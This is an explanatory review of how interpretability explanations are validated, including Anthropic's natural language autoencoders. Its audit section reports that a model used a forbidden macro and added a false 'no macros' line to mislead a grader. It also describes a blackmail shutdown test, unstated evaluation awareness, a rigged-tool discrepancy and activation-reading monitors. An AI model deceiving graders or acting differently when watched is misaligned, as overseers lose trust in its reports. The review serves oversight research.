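In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts this account for some experiments but argues that it often fails when scientists compare the results of models. Moving molecules can explain why pollen jiggles. But if several epidemic models predict that a policy will work, the fact that it would work doesn't explain their predictions unless the models are good at detecting whether such policies work, which is part of what their agreement was supposed to show.

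Many interpretability methods, such as LIME and SAEs, seem closer to the epidemic models than to Brown's experiments, because their results come from a second model. Swapping a postcode is closer to an experiment, because the loan model itself produces the result.

### Explanatory robustness

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn robustness into a set of criteria for explanations of AI. They call an explanation robust only if different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same case, and different explanations of different cases. In symbols, if X(z) and Y(z) are two methods' explanations of a case z, the first condition is

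d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

where φ converts Y's output into X's format, d measures the distance between explanations, and ε is the largest difference the analyst will tolerate. For two sufficiently different cases z and w, the distance between X(z) and φ(Y(w)) should exceed some threshold. Since different cases sometimes do deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version, in which such matches only have to be rare.

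The second condition identifies methods that agree whatever they are given. It serves the same purpose as Campbell and Fiske's requirement that scores for different traits should differ.

Schuster and Boge also require each method to pass a similar test before anyone compares it with another method. It should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The circuit-finding method EAP-IG would have trouble passing this test, since its component circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. Schuster and Boge's own example is heat-map methods that gave strikingly similar results for trained and untrained networks.

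These criteria are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. Two methods that blank out fields could meet all of them with explanations that are stable and suitably varied but all wrong in the same way. The analyst chooses d, φ and ε, and a generous tolerance makes agreement easy. Schuster and Boge ran no experiments, and they leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being correct.

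### Judging whether methods are independent

Without planted answers, the analyst can't see whether two methods make the same errors. She can only look at what the methods have in common, starting with their mathematics.

Two methods can agree because they have a common origin. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five attribution methods and one based on attention weights, using DistilBERT, a small transformer, and five text datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

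Only two of the fifteen pairs of methods ever had an agreement score above 0.29. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP scored between 0.39 and 0.55, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP scored between 0.45 and 0.60. In both pairs, the second method is built on the first. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same quantity, but never scored above 0.18 with each other.

Methods that don't share an origin can also agree. LIME and integrated gradients work quite differently, but their agreement reached 0.65 on film reviews with an older and simpler kind of network.

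Some similarities between methods are harder to spot. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites a framework that treats LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods as all ways of approximating the model near a single input with a simpler function. If the model behaves too erratically near that input for any simple function to describe it, all six methods could mislead.

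Using different data protects against quirks of a particular sample. But the metric mattered far more than the prompts in Mahale's experiments, so two studies with different prompts and the same metric may be less independent than they look.

Shared assumptions can be easy to miss because they are in the settings. Many attribution methods compare the real input with a neutral one. Neely and colleagues used the same padding token, a meaningless filler, for every method that needed a neutral input. If DistilBERT responds oddly to that token, the results of several methods would be distorted. But Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does little harm if it is already well established.

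A separate research team may avoid the first team's coding errors and have less stake in the result, but it may still share the first team's assumptions. The twelve models of group selection shared assumptions even though they came from biologists on both sides of the debate. Separate teams can also use the same software. Neely and colleagues took all five attribution methods from one library, so a second team using that library would inherit any bugs in it.

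Despite these difficulties, researchers often use agreement to test new methods. A catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 19 publications that compare a method's explanations with those of other methods. According to the catalogue, checking one method against another may spread shared biases.

### Methods that answer different questions

Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two methods can disagree and both be right. Suppose the loan model's score rises with income up to £40,000 and then stays flat, and an applicant earns £90,000. A plain gradient gives income an attribution of zero, because earning slightly more or less would not change the score. Integrated gradients, starting from an income of zero, gives income credit for the whole rise. Both attributions are accurate, but the gradient describes the effect of a small change and integrated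 gradients describes the difference from having no income.

This is why Schuster and Boge compare only methods with the same goal. Neely and colleagues go further and doubt that there is always one ideal ranking. They suggest that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

Anyone can use this defence after the fact to excuse any conflict. It is more convincing if the analyst writes down what each method measures before seeing the results. She can also compare the methods on a claim that both can test. If she ran both on applicants with a wide range of incomes, they would show that income affects the loan model's output, even though they disagree about this applicant.

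### Training a model so that methods agree

Networks can also be trained to make explanation methods agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to reduce both prediction error and the disagreement between two attribution methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients. They called the penalty for disagreement PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer). A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight goes to agreement instead of accuracy.

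Agreement here is the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order. Random rankings would agree on half the pairs. On held-out California housing data, setting λ to 0.5 raised agreement between the two methods used in training from 87% to 96%. It also raised agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, linear model |
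|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, by at most 1.7 percentage points. In the housing data, however, that loss was half of the network's advantage over a linear model, which is simple enough to need no separate explanation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the methods had started to agree on meaningless explanations. They added random features to the data, retrained, and counted how often a random feature appeared in a method's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%, when chance alone would give over 98%. The explanations had clearly not become meaningless, although for SHAP on the housing data the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

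The penalty increases agreement by changing the network. Networks trained with it behaved more like linear models, whose gradients are the same everywhere, so gradient methods would naturally agree about them. Greater linearity can't be the whole mechanism, because another way of making the networks more linear barely improved agreement.

The methods may therefore be agreeing on something true about the retrained network. But we learn little about the original network from that agreement, and it is weaker evidence than it would have been without the penalty. Training rewarded the network whenever the two methods matched, whether or not they were right, so they are now more likely to agree on a false explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

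### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In the calculation, the analyst also assumed that a test can separate a true explanation from a false one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for the first input without the second, then for the second without the first. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they give different accounts of what the neurons are doing.

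The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it from both ends:

1. They listed every possible circuit and ran each one alone, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.
2. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid labellings, which makes 45,543 in total.
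3. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose activations could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values.
4. They tested each match by intervening. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

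The totals overstate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The more serious result is that both algorithms passed a causal test, applied without error to a tiny network, even though they are incompatible accounts of how the network worked.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

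It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, so a model that does many things might also have fewer. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

A test that true and false explanations pass equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1. Passing it leaves the analyst's probability at 0.30, and so does passing ten more like it. Two methods might also choose the same explanation out of thousands because both favour small circuits, in which case their agreement would reflect that shared preference rather than whether the explanation is right.

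One reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either.

Whether this reply works depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation based on income may serve as well as one based on postcode if the bank only wants to forecast how many applicants its model will refuse, but the two lead to opposite answers if a regulator asks whether the model uses postcodes. Explanations that match on every tested input may also lead to different predictions on new ones, unlike the two versions of mechanics.

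### Assumptions behind causal claims

If several explanations pass a test, a researcher needs further assumptions to conclude that one of them is right. Economists call these identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers rarely state them, and report a good score as if it were enough to show that an explanation is right. They list what four common measurements leave untested.

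| Method | What researchers usually report | What they assume | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The patch acts only through the proposed circuit, and the circuit is complete | The effect travels through a parallel or normally dormant path |
| Turning an SAE feature up or down | Change in behaviour | The SAE's features are the model's own basic units | The feature matters, but another SAE would divide the activations differently |
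| Matching a network to an algorithm | Agreement under matching interventions | The match is real, and the search did not create it | The search finds a spurious match |
| Probing, then ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept sits in one small part, and the ablation removes all of it | The concept is spread out, so removing one part has no effect |

The table is also useful for choosing a second method. Two patching methods that agree on a circuit may both be wrong about parallel paths, so their agreement doesn't test what they assume about those paths. Ablating the suspected parallel path would test this directly.

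Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate.

Their evidence that the problem is widespread is weaker than their argument. They first audited ten papers, which they chose deliberately and one person coded. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partially. The two that kept them separate were both about how such scores can be misleading.

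In a second audit, two people coded each of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a score as support for a causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could easily have missed one in the main text.

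## What does cross-checking an explanation look like in practice?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic faced these problems when they began using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate the company's own models. An NLA turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anyone with the model's input text can check the claims about that text. The more valuable claims are about what the model was planning or assuming, and the researchers had to find other evidence to check those.

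### Two models and a reconstruction score

Both of an NLA's language models start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor, which rebuilds activations, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

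Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

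An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. To give it a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions.

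Training rewards only reconstruction, so the descriptions don't have to be readable. The two models could score well using a private code in which "apple" meant a legal document and "pear" meant a recipe. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

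But a false sentence has an ordinary meaning too. If a description names the wrong Korean king, the reconstructor can still infer that the passage is about Korean history.

The verbalizer may also add things that the activation doesn't contain. Because it is a capable language model, it might infer a dispute about rent from an activation that represents only a landlord and a tenant, and include the dispute in its description. Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply much simpler operations to an activation, so they are presumably less able to add such details.

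### The tool that returned 492

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked an arithmetic question with the answer 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

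The model might have been trying to mislead the user about what the tool returned, or it might have worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that the model had calculated 491 in advance and looked back at that result when it answered. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

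They checked this account with an attribution graph built from SAE features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original question, before the tool had run. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model used both features when it answered, but relied more on the one for numbers ending in 91.

Attribution graphs have errors too, but this one helps rule out the possibility that the verbalizer did the sum itself. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could have read the question from the activation, calculated 491, and described the answer as if the model had already calculated it. An SAE is far too simple to do the sum, so its feature for 91 is good evidence that the model had done it. Schupbach recommends this kind of second method.

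The graph supports only the arithmetic half of the account. The features the researchers describe are about the two numbers, so the conclusion about deception still depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception. That is weaker evidence, because descriptions can leave out something the model represents.

### Replies in the wrong language

The Russian reply that led researchers to faulty training data was one of several cases in which early versions of Opus 4.6 switched languages when the user had written only in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

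In a search of the NLA descriptions for the names of languages, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. If the verbalizer had just been prone to mentioning foreign languages, it would have named the wrong ones too.

The model does not seem to have relied on the word "vodka", an obvious clue in the Russian conversation. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

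The model seemed to settle on a language from very little evidence. It would learn to do this if someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers suspected this mistake before they found it in the training data.

This is better corroboration than a second method of reading the same activations, because the NLA had no influence on what was in the training data. The hypothesis was also specific. A large training set probably contains many kinds of mistake, so finding an arbitrary one would be weak evidence, but English prompts paired with foreign replies would produce exactly this behaviour. Retraining the model without those examples would test the cause more directly.

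### Editing a description

Even an accurate description of an activation does not show that the model uses the information described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it does by editing descriptions and feeding the changes back into the model.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The experiment had four steps:

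1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. Use the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations.
3. Subtract the original's activation from the edited one's, which leaves a direction representing the edit.
4. Add that direction to the model's own activation at the end of the first line, and let the model write the second.

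When the researchers added enough of the direction, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The subtraction in step 3 largely cancels whatever the two descriptions share, including any false claims. A successful edit is therefore evidence only for the part of the description that changed.

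The result may also have a less interesting explanation, which is that a direction made from text about mice makes the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was given instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, so that they referred to even numbers as penalised. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had more effect than adding a random direction.

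The edit did not work by promoting the words it contained, so the descriptions had probably captured something the model's choice depended on. But the behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward could greatly change how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

Checking each description with its own experiment takes a lot of work. An easier check is whether SAE features from the same activation support the description's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement, but they say the agreement is hard to measure precisely because descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture.

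Suppose a description claims that a passage mentions Jungjong, a Korean king, and the SAE has an active feature for Korean history. A lenient marker would count the feature as support for the whole claim, and a strict marker as support for only part of it. The feature would be just as active if the passage mentioned another Korean king, so we can't use the SAE to check the name. Specific details like names are what NLAs most often get wrong.

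The two methods are not fully independent, since both learn by rebuilding activations. They could also agree about Korean history simply because the passage is about it. The analyst in the loan example would learn more by also comparing each description with the features of an unrelated passage. If the markers often found support there too, lenient marking would explain most of the agreement.

### A suspicion that no one can observe

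Anthropic uses simulations to see how its models would behave in dangerous situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. If the model suspects that the situation is staged, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing to suggest that it doubted the scenario. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

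The researchers couldn't observe the model's suspicion directly, so they tested the descriptions through a prediction. If the descriptions track suspicion, references to testing should appear more often when conditions make the model more suspicious and less often when they make it less so.

To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and produced a description at each one. An automatic grader then checked the descriptions for references to a test. If any of the 50 contained one, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of a hand-marked sample.

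The researchers first compared evaluations with ordinary use. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise level. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations on the Claude website.

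The 5% line is approximate, because two positives in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true noise level anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 26% is clearly above that range, but a rate of 6% falls within it and could be noise.

The other two tests changed the conditions directly. In one, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated a prompt announcing a test from a similar prompt that didn't. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added this direction while the model worked, and fell on all six when they subtracted it. The other test was the switch to more realistic prompts, which Claude wrote for eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several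 differences were small enough to be noise.

Each test fails to rule out a different alternative explanation. Evaluations look different from ordinary messages, and realistic prompts look different from exam questions. The verbalizer might therefore be recognising test-like text from the activation and commenting on it, even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested. This is more of a concern because the grader counted phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model could recognise that a problem resembles one from a familiar benchmark without suspecting that anyone is testing it.

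The experiment with the added direction is less open to this objection because the prompts stayed the same. But adding a direction for "this is a test" puts that information into the activations, so we would expect the descriptions to mention it. The subtraction is more informative because it reduced references that were there without any intervention. This suggests that those references came from something in the model's activations and not just from the verbalizer's habits.

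Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. They recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions, because the measure is not calibrated. A score of 20%, for example, does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

One reason is the arbitrary rule that a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags just one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. If it wrongly flagged one in 200, about 22% would.

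The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail simulation, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly due to sampling, because if a suspicion takes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions at the tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. So the absence of earlier references to deception in the arithmetic case is weak evidence.

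Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. A model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly.

### When descriptions are false

To measure how often NLA explanations contain false claims, the researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model pick out claims that it could check against the passage. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations.

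The false claims were usually related to the text. One description of a passage on Korean history referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals, which the passage did not mention by that name. Others were stranger, as when a description for the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each passage, and found that claims in the final description were more often true if they had also appeared in the earlier ones. Checking whether a claim recurs is therefore useful in practice, but the ten descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to associate Korean history with one particular king, it may name him in all ten descriptions.

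Reconstruction gives a weaker signal. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

A higher FVE does not reliably mean fewer false claims either, since the FVE rose during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The descriptions did become more informative. Scores improved with training on five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three compared, but it scored best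 on four of the five tests.

These error rates are all for claims about the text. The rate for claims about the model's plans or suspicions could be higher or lower, and no one can measure it directly. A claim that is false about the text might still be true of the model. For example, if a passage is about to name a king, the model may already represent the likely candidates. A description that wrongly includes one of them in the passage would then be partly right about the activation.

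### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction doesn't force descriptions to be true, their accuracy may depend heavily on the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt to Claude Opus 4.5 "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the warm start matters by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changing only the guesses that Claude supplied.

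The researchers first ended every guess with a harmless nonsense sentence, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of the 780 training steps. The researchers then had Claude add a love of Carthage to the guesses themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city.

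These results are reassuring about biases that add the same remark for every activation. Such a remark doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up limited space. A bias that varies with the input could be more persistent, because it carries information.

In the most serious test, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. They then compared the resulting NLA with one trained normally, using a newer Claude model to judge whether each claim was true of the passage.

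| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | True claims after warm start | True claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses reached nearly the same FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still wrong. The researchers call these claims "implausible" instead of false because a claim that is wrong about the passage could conceivably be right about the model's computation. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

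A mostly false description may work because a small part of it is true. Even when Claude invented things, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation. An NLA trained using only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the passage in regular ways that the reconstructor learns to decode.

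The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own training run for the same model. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although different models did the grading, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A larger NLA trained on more data might behave differently. But the result shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

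Claude could see the passage when it supplied its guesses, so it could be right about the passage, but it had no access to what the other model was thinking. If the accuracy of an NLA comes largely from its warm start, there is less reason to expect it to be accurate about hidden plans and suspicions, which no one can check, than about the topic of a text.

### How far Anthropic relied on the descriptions

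Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes instead of trusting single claims, and looking for independent evidence before fully believing them. Its researchers used the descriptions this way when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case they investigated, Mythos Preview had completed a task with a macro, a kind of automated shortcut, after being told not to use one. It had also added a line to its code stating that it had used no macros. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant to mislead the grader with that line. NLAs have also helped automated auditors find a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model.

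The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. This limit is manageable in an investigation, where researchers can pick out the passages that matter and spend time corroborating what they find. It is a bigger obstacle to continuous monitoring of a model.

Anthropic still wants monitors that read activations, because it expects a model's written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team did not yet consider them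 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

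## Does a description of a model part predict when that part is active?

An NLA describes one activation, at one token of one text. Researchers also write descriptions of neurons and SAE features that should hold for every text, such as "fires on colour words", where "fires" means that the activation rises above zero or some other threshold. A neuron with this description should fire on "magenta", even in a sentence that nobody looked at when writing the description. Anyone who has the model can check this prediction by running the sentence through it and reading the neuron's activation.

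### The simulation test

Researchers at OpenAI turned this idea into a score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL and to test each description:

1. GPT-4 receives passages along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
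2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, but predictions with a high correlation can still include mistakes. Suppose a neuron's activations on eight tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 10 for the third token and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 0.88, even though GPT-4 missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired.

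OpenAI reported that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. For SAE features, however, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that descriptions by the open model Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as a human's.

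### What a high score can hide

Each simulation score came from ten passages. Five contained the neuron's strongest activations, and five were chosen at random from GPT-2's training text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain why such a test rarely catches a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the description predicts those activations correctly. The error would show only if one of the five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

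Huang and colleagues therefore took 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on passages chosen to expose mistakes. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the description.

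They measured precision, the share of cases matching the description in which the neuron fires, and recall, the share of the neuron's firings that match the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The neuron described as firing on "color-related words", for example, didn't fire on "magenta", and the one for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have better precision and recall, although all the scores lay in a narrow range.

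The precision figure has its own bias because "magenta" counts as much as "red" in GPT-3.5's list, although "red" is much more common in ordinary text. A neuron that fires on common colour words but not rare ones would have higher precision on ordinary text than on the list.

### How the test set changes the score

The choice of test set affects how well a description scores. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 snippets of ordinary text. Its description matches 80 of the snippets, and the feature fires on 40 of those. A researcher could test the description on all 10,000 snippets, or on a smaller set of the 100 firing snippets and 100 silent ones picked at random.

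| | All 10,000 snippets | 100 firing and 100 silent snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets that match and fire | 40 | 40 |
| Snippets that match but are silent | 40 | 0.4 on average |
| Precision | 50% | 99% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 70% |

Precision nearly doubles because the smaller set leaves out almost all of the 40 false matches. Recall stays the same because both sets contain every snippet on which the feature fires. Accuracy, the share of all snippets classified correctly, is especially misleading on ordinary text. A description that matched nothing would also be 99% accurate, because the feature fires on only 1% of snippets.

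Many published scores come from sets like the smaller one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a model designed to keep most neurons silent at any moment, and tests each neuron's description on ten snippets where the neuron fires and ten where it doesn't. The average accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That was 43% higher than for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, so the new model's neurons seem easier to describe. But ten silent snippets are too few to measure precision well. In the example above, ten random silent snippets would include one of the false matches only about 4% of the time.

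Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing harder silent snippets. If the 100 silent snippets included all 40 false matches, precision would fall back to 50%. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open interpretability tools, tried to find such snippets by looking at features with directions similar to that of the feature being tested.

### Cheaper tests

Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million features this way would cost about $4,700 with GPT-4o mini, a small model. It also developed tests in which the scoring model only has to answer yes or no, which would cost about $125.

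In detection, the scoring model reads a description and several snippets, and picks the snippets on which the feature should be active. If the description is "words for American football positions, specifically tight end", the model should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Detection is lenient because the scoring model doesn't have to identify which word made the feature fire. The vaguer description "American football" would also lead it to pick the Gronkowski sentence. Fuzzing is meant to expose such vague descriptions. The researchers mark words in each snippet, and the scoring model judges whether the feature fires on those words. Marking "tight end" is correct, for example, but marking the word "about" in a snippet on football coaches is not. But in EleutherAI's early trials, the scoring model was very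 bad at recognising wrongly marked snippets, so a good fuzzing score was weak evidence that a description was precise.

In another test, a language model writes new text that should make the feature fire. EleutherAI asked for ten passages per description and counted how many made the feature fire. Every passage is supposed to fit the description, so this tests precision directly. For many descriptions, none of the passages worked, either because the description left out some necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

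Testing a description by writing new text to fit it gives much less information about recall. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If someone described it as "stop" after "don't" and wrote ten passages containing "don't stop", all ten would activate the feature. The test would not show that the feature also fires on "won't stop".

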